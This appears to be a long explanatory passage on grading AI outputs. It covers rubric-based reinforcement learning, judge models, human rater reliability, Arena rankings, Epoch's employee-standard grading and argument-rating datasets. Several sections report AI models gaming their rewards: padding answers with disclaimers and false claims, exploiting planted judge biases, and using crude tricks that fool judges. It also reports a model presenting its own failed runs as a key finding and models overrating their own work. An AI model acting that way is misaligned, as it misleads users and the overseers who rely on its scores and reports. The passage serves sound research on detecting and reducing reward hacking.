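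### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Answer C beat Answer B under the official's original rubric even though every verdict was correct, so a better judge would not have helped. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to 500 prompts from the original medical model and from the version trained with the strong judge. The panel models did this once with the rubric and once without it.

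With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
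| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%, while the rest fitted neither type. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor is easy to write and fits nearly any medical answer.

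Presence criteria are easier to write because a good answer contains a limited number of important facts, while there are countless ways to mislead or go off topic. This kind of rubric rewards a model for adding material. The model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims in them rose too. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The answers that satisfied the rubric best therefore contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, but the correct statements around an error don't help a patient who acts on it.

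This is still a correlation. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues leave that to later work.

### How far to trust these results

No doctor compared the trained model's answers with the original's, so the 78.4% shows that judge models without a rubric prefer the original's answers, which doesn't necessarily make them better. The judges' instructions also pushed them towards the original, because they named conciseness as one of five qualities and said to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a judge with more neutral instructions might have chosen the original less often. However, judge models usually favor longer answers, so the preference for shorter ones went against a known bias.

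On HealthBench, by contrast, training with the strong judge raised the score from 21.4 to 31.6 by criteria that doctors wrote. But HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to presence criteria, so it could have the same fault. When the same judges compared the two models' answers to HealthBench prompts without a rubric, they still rated the trained model slightly lower overall, 4.41 against 4.64. The trained model's answers probably covered more of what a medical answer should include but were worse at leaving things out, so which model is better depends on how much a reader minds the extra material.

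The panel's imperfect accuracy also makes the exploitation rate less reliable. On answers that medical and scientific experts had marked, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and failures equally. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of that judge's new credits, and some of those rejections may be mistakes. The weak judge scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which makes its much higher exploitation rate easier to believe.

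Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and a second run might differ. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since lent some support to their finding about weak judges, using a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The medical model's score from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked around step 240 and then fell, even as its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. In science, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak. This isn't a fully independent replication, since the work also comes mostly from Scale AI and uses rubrics from the same collection.

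### Which loopholes a model finds

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores mostly averages out over many answers, but a model can learn to produce whatever feature the grader is biased towards. Reward hacking, in these terms, is when the part of the score that comes from bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

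Nobody can observe the parts separately in ordinary training, so the researchers introduced a bias of their own. They added 0.5 to a judge's normal score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

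The damage also lowered test scores. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. An ordinary training run raised the score to 47.4, while a run with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. However, some of the affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a judge model, perhaps because its judge also gave higher scores for the same habits.

The model took from 68 to 478 steps to start exploiting a bias. It started sooner when the favored feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, presumably because rewarding those answers also made the feature more common. If that holds generally, length and tidy headings would be among the first things a model exploits, since careful answers often have both. The evidence is six runs with artificial bonuses, so this is only a plausible guess.

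A study from November 2026 tried to predict the loophole before training starts. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the idea is that a model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They multiply these two rates to get the trick's "exposure":

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

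With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time gets about six false rewards per step. A trick that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers gets fewer than one. The model should learn the first trick sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

The tricks in the experiment were crude, such as answering a maths problem with a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", which some judges accept as correct. A model exploited a trick in 12 of 36 training runs. The first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one that fooled the judge most often in only six. The researchers recorded their predictions before a further ten runs and were right in nine.

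Exploitation appeared only on hard prompts. GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, which may explain this. When a model rarely solves a problem, a false reward may be the only reward in the group, so it has a large effect on training. On an easy problem, several correct answers also earn rewards, so a false one has less effect.

These experiments used maths problems with reference answers and a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. The model almost never produced the tricks by itself (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so the researchers first trained it on examples of them. Results with rubrics could differ because an answer can earn partial credit. Still, the work by Lyu and colleagues shows why it is useful for anyone using a rubric to check what the model already writes as well as what the judge gets wrong, since models routinely write stock disclaimers and vague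 near misses.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

Some rubrics are wrong from the beginning. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built a benchmark of 169 tasks in which a question demands a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. An honest answer has to admit this. The test has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric.
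2. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible.
3. A judge model scores this answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. A checking model compares the attacker's answer with a prepared list of what the documents do and don't support.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker scores at least as high as the honest answer while making an unsupported claim.

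One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials means no effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, that the documents give no basis for a probability, scored 36. Training against this rubric would teach a model to give a confident number when evidence is missing.

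Eleven models wrote rubrics for the 150 tasks in the main test. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, and the other nine models fell in between. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the attacker never exploited rubrics based on the prepared lists, so sound rubrics are possible for these questions if someone has already worked out what the evidence supports. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the number of exploited rubrics on those hard tasks only from 16 to 10 for Opus 5 and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5.

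The percentages depend heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores. Opus 5 found that 33% were exploited, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76%. The other two models also flagged all 15 cases that Opus 5 flagged, which suggests that at least those are real, although all three models worked from the same lists and could share an error in them. The main results used Opus 5 as the checker, so they may be too low.

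The attacker also had the advantage of being able to read the rubric. A model in training has to discover what scores well by trial and error, though it gets thousands of attempts. The benchmark shows that the loopholes exist, but not how many of them a model would find in training.

### What the remedies achieve

Using a stronger judge has the clearest measured benefit. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut the final exploitation rate from 65% to about 20% and left the model almost four points higher on HealthBench. It also reduced the drop in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale. Some of the drop remained because a stronger judge applies an incomplete rubric more faithfully but does not supply what the rubric omits. A stronger judge also costs more. In the dropout study, the reference judge cost 20 times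 as much as the training judge per token read and 25 times as much per token written, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks.

A cheaper option is to stop training before the damage starts. The training judge's score is no help in finding that moment, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose using the model's own probabilities instead. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and measure how probable it finds that answer with the rubric in view and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

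gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if given the rubric. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has stopped improving on the rubric's criteria, regardless of the scores its judge gives.

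In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak medical judge, choosing the stopping point by the gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, across models of three sizes. Choosing it by the training judge's score lowered the panel's score by 0.45 to 1.81 points. The method is useful because it needs no outside judge, though the gains were modest.

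However, it can't detect an incomplete rubric, because a model can learn everything in a rubric and still neglect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet when the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

An AI agent can also look for the start of the hacking by reading the training logs and comparing early answers with late ones. Wang and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on biases they had planted. On average, it was off by 20 steps from the estimated start. Monitors that looked at one answer at a time failed to detect three of the six cases.

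Rubric Dropout tries to make long training safer. At each step it removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. All the answers to one prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The reasoning is that some criteria, such as "well organized", appear in many rubrics, and a model can satisfy them everywhere with one template. If such a criterion counts only some of the time, learning the template pays less. These are the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

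| | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half dropped | Average late in training, full rubric | Average late in training, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science model's score fell 16 points from its peak. A developer who could recognize the peak would do better to train without dropout and stop there, since the best score without dropout is 10 points above the late average with dropout.

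The evidence that dropout helps in medicine is weak. The largest medical gain that Yang and colleagues report is 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. They happened to train that configuration twice, and the other run averaged 23.1, no better than using the full rubric. "Block dropout", which removes similarly worded criteria together, beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but the earlier pair of runs gives the opposite result. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes. An alternative to dropout, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

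Unlike these methods, RubricArmor adds criteria that the rubric lacks, and it does so before training begins (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Rubric Armor*, 2026). One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer approves. The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France asks only for the city's name, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a check on location. Like the Paris answer, Answer C meets every criterion in its rubric, the official's, despite a serious defect.

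The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came mostly from better wording. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

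They then trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. Its lead held when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, which suggests the models weren't just padding their answers. But they didn't track an exploitation rate during this training, and judge models graded the results, so the evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is indirect. The method also depends on a model detecting the defect. If the attacker and the confirming model both treated a lack of trials as proof of no effect, the defect in the ivermectin rubric would remain after every round.

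Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest adding absence criteria for known faults and updating rubrics during training as new faults appear. Both changes address the omissions directly, but the researchers tested neither. Absence criteria written by a model may not help much. In an earlier test, *Rubrics as Rewards* removed all of them from its rubrics and got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%. Its researchers suspected that models have trouble predicting another model's mistakes. Someone who reads the answers during training can see the mistakes without having to predict them. For now, developers can check whether a rubric leaves something out by having graders who have never seen it compare the trained model's answers with the original model's every few hundred steps.

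## Human judgement as the standard

Most tests of a judge model compare its verdicts with people's. This treats people as the standard for every other way of grading, which makes sense only if they can recognise good reasoning without knowing the right answer. Researchers can test this by asking people to grade arguments about problems whose answers someone else knows but they don't.

### Choosing the better argument

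Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, ran this test as part of a programme to help intelligence analysts write better-reasoned reports. They first collected arguments from 18 teams of 5 to 21 people, who had 48 hours to solve a set of problems with known answers. The problems included syllogisms, a probability puzzle, an estimate of the number of candies in a jar and a photo whose place and time the team had to identify. Each team explained its answers, which produced 279 arguments averaging 162 words.

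Other people then read each problem with two teams' arguments side by side and picked the better justified argument. They could not call a tie and were not told which answers were right. The novice raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The expert raters were five postdoctoral researchers and a doctoral student who had taught logic and marked students' work in it. Three novices judged each pair, and for nine of the problems, two experts did too.

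| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 218 | 6 |
| Chose the argument for the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| The same, on the nine problems that both groups rated | 66% | 76% |
| Agreement between raters | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Median time per comparison | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

Guessing would give about 50% for both accuracy and agreement, so the agreement figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.41 and 0.62. In an earlier account of the work, *Measuring quality of general reasoning*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2022) called the raters' speed perhaps the most surprising finding. But raters had usually read both arguments before in other pairs, and the mean time per comparison was closer to half a minute.

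### What the raters were responding to

Agreement between raters measures only reliability. This study also tests what psychologists call criterion validity, by comparing the raters' choices with how accurate each team's answer was, which the raters couldn't see. Few studies of human grading can do this, because people usually grade work for which no such criterion exists.

The experts were right 74.4% of the time but agreed with each other on 81% of pairs. If their mistakes were random lapses, equally likely on every pair, two experts would agree on only 62% of pairs (0.744² + 0.256²). Some of the difference must come from easy pairs, on which nearly everyone is right. But agreement can exceed accuracy only if raters tend to choose the same wrong argument on some pairs. The comparison is rough because the 81% also includes pairs whose answers were equally accurate, but it suggests that the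 experts shared an idea of a good argument that only partly matched the truth.

The results for single problems were similar. On one critical-reasoning problem, novices chose the argument for the more accurate answer only 36% of the time, well below chance, although most teams had solved it. On the probability puzzle, novices scored 52% and experts 44%.

In that puzzle, a person comes from one of two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 20% have a pilot's licence, and in Group B, 60% do. The person has no licence, and the task is to find the probability that they belong to Group A. Group A has 80 people without a licence and Group B has 40, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team wrote out this count in a few lines. Another gave a longer derivation using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and got 25%. Its algebra was correct, but it had calculated the probability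 for someone who does have a licence. A rater who did not redo the calculation could easily have preferred the second argument.

Length seems to explain part of the raters' success. An argument's word count had a correlation of 0.27 with the accuracy of its answer, while the share of comparisons it won had a correlation of 0.34 among novices and 0.41 among experts. Novices' votes therefore predicted accuracy only a little better than word count did. Nobody in this study was padding arguments to win votes, and length might be a worse guide to accuracy if writers did so.

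The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the raters' preferences from 121 features of the text, such as comparisons with past cases. It did well on new arguments about the same problems, but on new problems it was worse than word count at predicting accuracy.

If the experts' errors were random, J in Gupta and Joshi's formula would be about 0.49, and a model trained on their judgements would still learn at roughly half speed. But the model could also learn to give answers that cause the errors the experts share.

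Accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for good reasoning. A team can argue well and still get the wrong answer, and the study counts a rater who prefers that team's argument as mistaken. A rater can also solve the problem herself and pick whichever team agrees with her. Novices scored 98% on a visual puzzle from an intelligence test, which probably reflects their ability to see the answer more than their ability to judge an argument.

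### Questions with no solution

The best evidence that people can also recognise good reasoning about a question that nobody has solved comes from a problem that asked teams to identify the source of a text. Only 17% of the answers were right, but novices picked the argument for the more accurate answer 74% of the time. Few of the novices could have found the source unaided in a few seconds, so the better arguments probably contained evidence that they could recognise as good. Similarly, a reader of the bus-lane answers may not think of looking up last year's traffic counts, but she can see why they matter once Answer B mentions them.

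However, most of the problems included all the information needed to solve them. A policy memo relies on facts that aren't on the page, and an argument about breaking a promise to a dying relative relies on premises that readers may reasonably reject. When the raters couldn't follow a problem well enough to check the steps, as seems to have happened with the probability puzzle, they did no better than guessing. The 74.4% figure is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for conceptual questions.

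Another of the study's tests doesn't need a known answer, so anyone could repeat it with ethical questions. Marcoci and colleagues expected larger teams to write better arguments, and raters tended to prefer those teams' arguments. They estimated that, given one argument from a team of 21 and one from a team of 5, novices would choose the larger team's 82% of the time and experts 85%. But larger teams also wrote longer arguments, and on the nine shared problems the correlation between team size and the share of comparisons won was below 0.2 for both novices and experts. A preference for larger teams' arguments would therefore be weak evidence of good judgement.

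### Grading intelligence reports

The US intelligence community has been trying to grade reasoning without an answer key for much longer than AI developers have. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, it set out its standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. An office under the Director of National Intelligence grades reports against these standards, which come close to a rubric for thorough reasoning. Among other things, analysts should describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue clearly and logically.

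Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether different people apply this rubric the same way. They recruited 41 postgraduate students who knew how marking rubrics work but had never seen this one. The students had half an hour to study it, then graded 27 reports on reasoning problems, with three students grading each report. They rated each report on eight criteria, from poor (0) to excellent (3), and the researchers added up the points.

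The intraclass correlation was only 0.29. In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report, and then graded new reports alone. Their intraclass correlation was 0.61, and the correlation between the students' scores and those of experienced evaluators also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

Universities often train graders this way, and the improvement is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The 0.61 comes from ten reports, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.89, so there might have been no real agreement. The researchers had also picked the reports on which the first group agreed least, and unusually bad results tend to improve when someone repeats the test. Students who had practised together graded the same report, so they may have learned one another's habits, though their closer match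 with the experienced evaluators suggests that they learned something about the rubric too.

Practice helped most with criteria such as uncertainty and alternatives. The students still disagreed about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements, and whether the argument was clear and logical. The Autorubric study found a similar problem with judge models, whose agreement was lowest on critical analysis. Perhaps the criteria themselves are hard for both people and models to apply.

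Agreement also depended on how the ratings were combined. Under an alternative scoring rule, a report reached a given level only if it met a minimum on every criterion. The intraclass correlation without training was zero under this rule, probably in part because a single low rating could lower a report's overall level.

All of these figures describe the combined scores of several graders. Marcoci and colleagues found that a single grader's reliability was low and that practice made a negligible difference. They conclude that no analyst should assess a report alone. At the government office, two evaluators already grade each report independently and discuss their grades, and a third then checks the result.

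ICD 203 also assumes that well-reasoned reports are more accurate, which these experiments didn't test. The later forced-choice study gives the idea some support, because the arguments raters preferred tended to have more accurate answers.

### Votes from the crowd

Anyone can choose between two answers, and the website Arena uses these choices to produce one of the best-known rankings of language models. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. The site then reveals which models wrote them.

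To turn such votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a strength s, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose model X wins 75 of 100 votes against model Y, and Y wins 60 of 100 against model Z. If Z has a strength of 1, Y's strength must be 1.5, since 1.5/2.5 is 60%. X's strength must be three times Y's, or 4.5. The formula predicts that X will beat Z 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of the time, although nobody has compared them. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a more familiar scale by taking 400 × log₁₀(strength) and adding a constant, which puts X 191 points above Y and Y 70 points above Z.

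Now suppose that X and Z do meet and X wins only 70 of 100 votes. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the whole set of votes most probable:

| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 75% | 70% |
| Y beats Z | 60% | 55% |
| X beats Z | 70% | 75% |

The formula assumes that a single number captures how good a model is. If 60 voters always prefer X because its answers are brief and 40 always prefer Y because its answers are detailed, X gets the same lead as it would if every voter chose it 60% of the time.

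For some prompts, the vote is nearly all that matters. Someone who wants a friendlier email to a landlord is the best judge of which version sounds friendlier. But voters don't have to check anything, and they often ask because they don't know the answer. If the city's question about the bus lane appeared on Arena, the voter would probably vote like the quick reader who preferred Answer C.

Companies can also tailor a model to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o on Arena, but the version on the site was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta had released to the public. Arena changed its policies in response. It can also adjust for length and formatting by adding terms for them to its rating formula. This removes the average advantage of longer or better-formatted replies, but it does not correct for false figures that voters fail to notice.

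### Grading a model like an employee

People at the research group Epoch AI carefully graded a few pieces of work by models against the standards for their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, from October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

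*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades models' work with a rubric of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee, and the score is the share of items met. It reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

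Their examples show why knowing the job helps a grader. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who had never run such an experiment might well have marked this as an insight. Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch's house style, put so much into one chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

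Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models tested in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so the index would not have shown this 17-point difference.

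One likely reason is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. Another is the small number of tasks. Suppose there were again 11 tasks and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so 17 points would be a little over two standard errors. A real difference on this kind of work would be likely, but its size would be uncertain. The standard also comes from a single organisation, and a design studio might rank the two models differently.

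Epoch couldn't have relied on the models for grading. Hong found that they ranked their own output above better human work, so their grades might have hidden much of the shortfall.

The Remote Labor Index is a similar test that uses freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI-made product with a paid professional's work on the same project. The main score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared.

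These figures look much worse than Epoch's, partly because they measure something different. If a model met 82% of the requirements on each of ten projects but never matched the professional, Epoch's method would give it 82% and the Remote Labor Index would give it zero. Comparison with a professional's work is useful because it shows evaluators what a client could have received. It works less well for a new research idea, because nobody has a finished example.

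### Cost and tired graders

The experts in the forced-choice study earned about A$40 an hour. At their average of 27 seconds per comparison, two of them would take 15 hours to judge 1,000 pairs, which would cost about A$600. Claude Opus 4.6 could judge the same number of pairs in both orders for about US$20. The arguments in the study were only 162 words long. If a policy memo takes an hour to read carefully, two graders would need 2,000 hours for 1,000 memos, and a training run may require far more grades than that.

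Raters can make fewer judgements by skipping comparisons whose results can probably be inferred from earlier ones. If argument A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Marcoci and colleagues tested this idea with a sorting method called an AVL tree. Raters compare a new argument with one near the middle of those already ranked, then with one near the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until they find its place. Ranking 1,000 arguments this way takes about 29,900 judgements with three raters for each comparison, while comparing every pair just once takes 499,500.

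Using fewer comparisons can make the ranking less accurate if the raters are unreliable, since one wrong choice early on sends an argument to the wrong half of the tree. With three novices per comparison, the tree's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the full set of comparisons. With one novice, the correlation fell to 0.58. It was 0.47 with one expert and 0.94 with two. Experts' choices were consistent in 90% of sets of three arguments, compared with 74% for novices and the 75% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

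Since judge models will still do most of the grading, the best use of experts' time is to grade a random sample of the same answers, to see how often the judge model is wrong and whether it grades too high or too low. They should repeat this during training, because a judge's accuracy in the first week is weak evidence of how well it grades the kinds of answers that the model being trained has since learned to write.

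Less is known about fatigue. Marcoci and colleagues describe the comparisons as monotonous, but they don't report whether raters got worse over time. Researchers could easily check this by repeating a few pairs near the end of a session, with the positions of the two arguments swapped. Tired raters probably rely more on length and headings, so short sessions may be worth the extra trouble.

### When experts disagree

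Suppose four transport planners grade two traffic memos out of ten. The first memo argues for closing a street to cars and gets 9, 9, 2 and 2. The second recommends a few new signs and gets 6 from everyone. The averages are 5.5 and 6, so training on them would favour the second memo, although half the planners think the first is excellent.

Whether to average the planners' scores depends on why they disagree. If two of them were in a hurry and missed a table of accident figures, their scores contain errors. Averaging over more planners would help, but asking those two to read the table would help more. If all four read everything and two care more about residents than about drivers, the average may not match any planner's view. The developer should then keep two scores, one for each set of priorities. Alternatively, the planners could judge something they are more likely to agree on, such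 as how well the memo supports its recommendation for a reader who cares mainly about residents.

To find out which kind of disagreement it is, the planners can grade alone, write down their reasons, read each other's and grade again. This resembles the Delphi method, which combines experts' opinions in rounds and which some teams in the forced-choice study used to solve their problems. The independent round has to come first because graders who hear a colleague's score tend to move their own towards it. The planner who missed the table will probably change her score, and a difference that remains after everyone has seen the same facts and reasons is more likely to be genuine. Discussion can also produce false agreement when junior graders give way to senior ones, so the original scores are worth keeping.

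Raters probably often have genuine disagreements about the questions that are hardest to check. People often disagreed about the research proposals in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. The next section covers how far raters agree about philosophical arguments.

### Persuasive answers

A human grader can also be talked into a wrong verdict. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

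People deciding whether to give to charity aren't grading an argument, and a grader looking for mistakes may be harder to persuade. But reinforcement learning from human approval gives a model thousands of chances to learn what persuades its graders, whether or not it is true. The logic teachers in the forced-choice study were right roughly three quarters of the time when judging teams that were trying to solve a problem. They might do considerably worse when judging a model that had learned to persuade them.

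Training can make graders more alert to how convincing a wrong answer can be. For example, a practice session like the one for ICD 203 could include fluent answers with a known flaw. A developer can also have another model restate each answer in plain prose before grading, which removes much of the confident tone but may lose part of the argument.

Models can help with checking too. A separate model might list unsourced claims, redo the calculations and look up the citations, leaving the verdict to the person. In Epoch's pilot experiment, it could have flagged the 22% of runs that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Judge models' high scores on JudgeBench suggest that they would be useful for finding objective mistakes, but they may be less useful for judging how much weight an argument deserves. Two models could also debate opposite sides in front of a human judge.

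Graders may accept whatever the assistant reports, including mistakes it shares with the model under test. The forced-choice experiment offers a way to measure this. A persuasive model could write arguments for wrong answers to problems with known solutions, and experts could compare them with sound arguments, with and without an assistant. If the experts' accuracy fell far below 74% and the assistant didn't restore it, their approval would be a poor guide on questions with no known solution.

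## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically find out its true answer, no widely accepted method would settle it, and people can still make progress by arguing about it. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, as are questions about free will and consciousness. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments can answer it, and neither is an unsolved problem in mathematics. Many topics contain both kinds of question. For example, what a fair voting system should do is a conceptual question, but a proof can settle whether five proposed fairness rules contradict each other.

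For questions whose answers can't be checked, they suggest rating single arguments for or against a conclusion rather than the conclusion itself. They think people disagree less about the quality of an argument than about who is right, especially if the rater can see the claim the argument attacks and what the other side has already conceded. They also think it sometimes helps to rate one quality of an argument at a time.

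### Two objections to utilitarianism

In the main example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could reply with the trolley problem. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the five, so consequences don't seem to be all that matters. Or Bob could point out that the theory has problems with infinite amounts of good. For instance, if the universe already contains infinite happiness, one more happy person doesn't increase the total.

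People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on a lot about these two objections. The trolley objection attacks the core of the theory, while the infinity objection concerns a special case. But the infinity objection is easier to make watertight, because the trolley objection always relies on intuition. The value of each objection also depends on what Alice has already said. If she had said she was only talking about finite amounts of good, the infinity objection would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already discussed the theory's uncomfortable verdicts, simply mentioning the trolley wouldn't add much.

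The example works less well when raters must judge how much damage the trolley objection does. A convinced utilitarian may see the reluctance to push someone as a bias and give the objection 0.2 out of 1, while an opponent would give it 0.7. They agree about what the objection attacks but not about whether it succeeds.

Rating arguments is also only useful if it helps people reach conclusions. Cooper and colleagues argue that it does, because people normally reach philosophical views by considering arguments. That seems right, but someone could have an accurate rating for every objection to utilitarianism and its rivals and still not know how to weigh them. The ratings cover one part of thorough reasoning, which is recognising the considerations that should change a conclusion.

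### The LMCA dataset

The researchers put the idea into practice in a dataset called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item has a position, which can be anything from one sentence to a long essay, and a critique that attacks it. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
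| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover ethics, politics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 paper. The researchers had judge models rate a large number of these and picked many on which the best judges disagreed, so the dataset contains a lot of critiques that are hard for models to rate.

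LMCA has since grown. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed with Anthropic:

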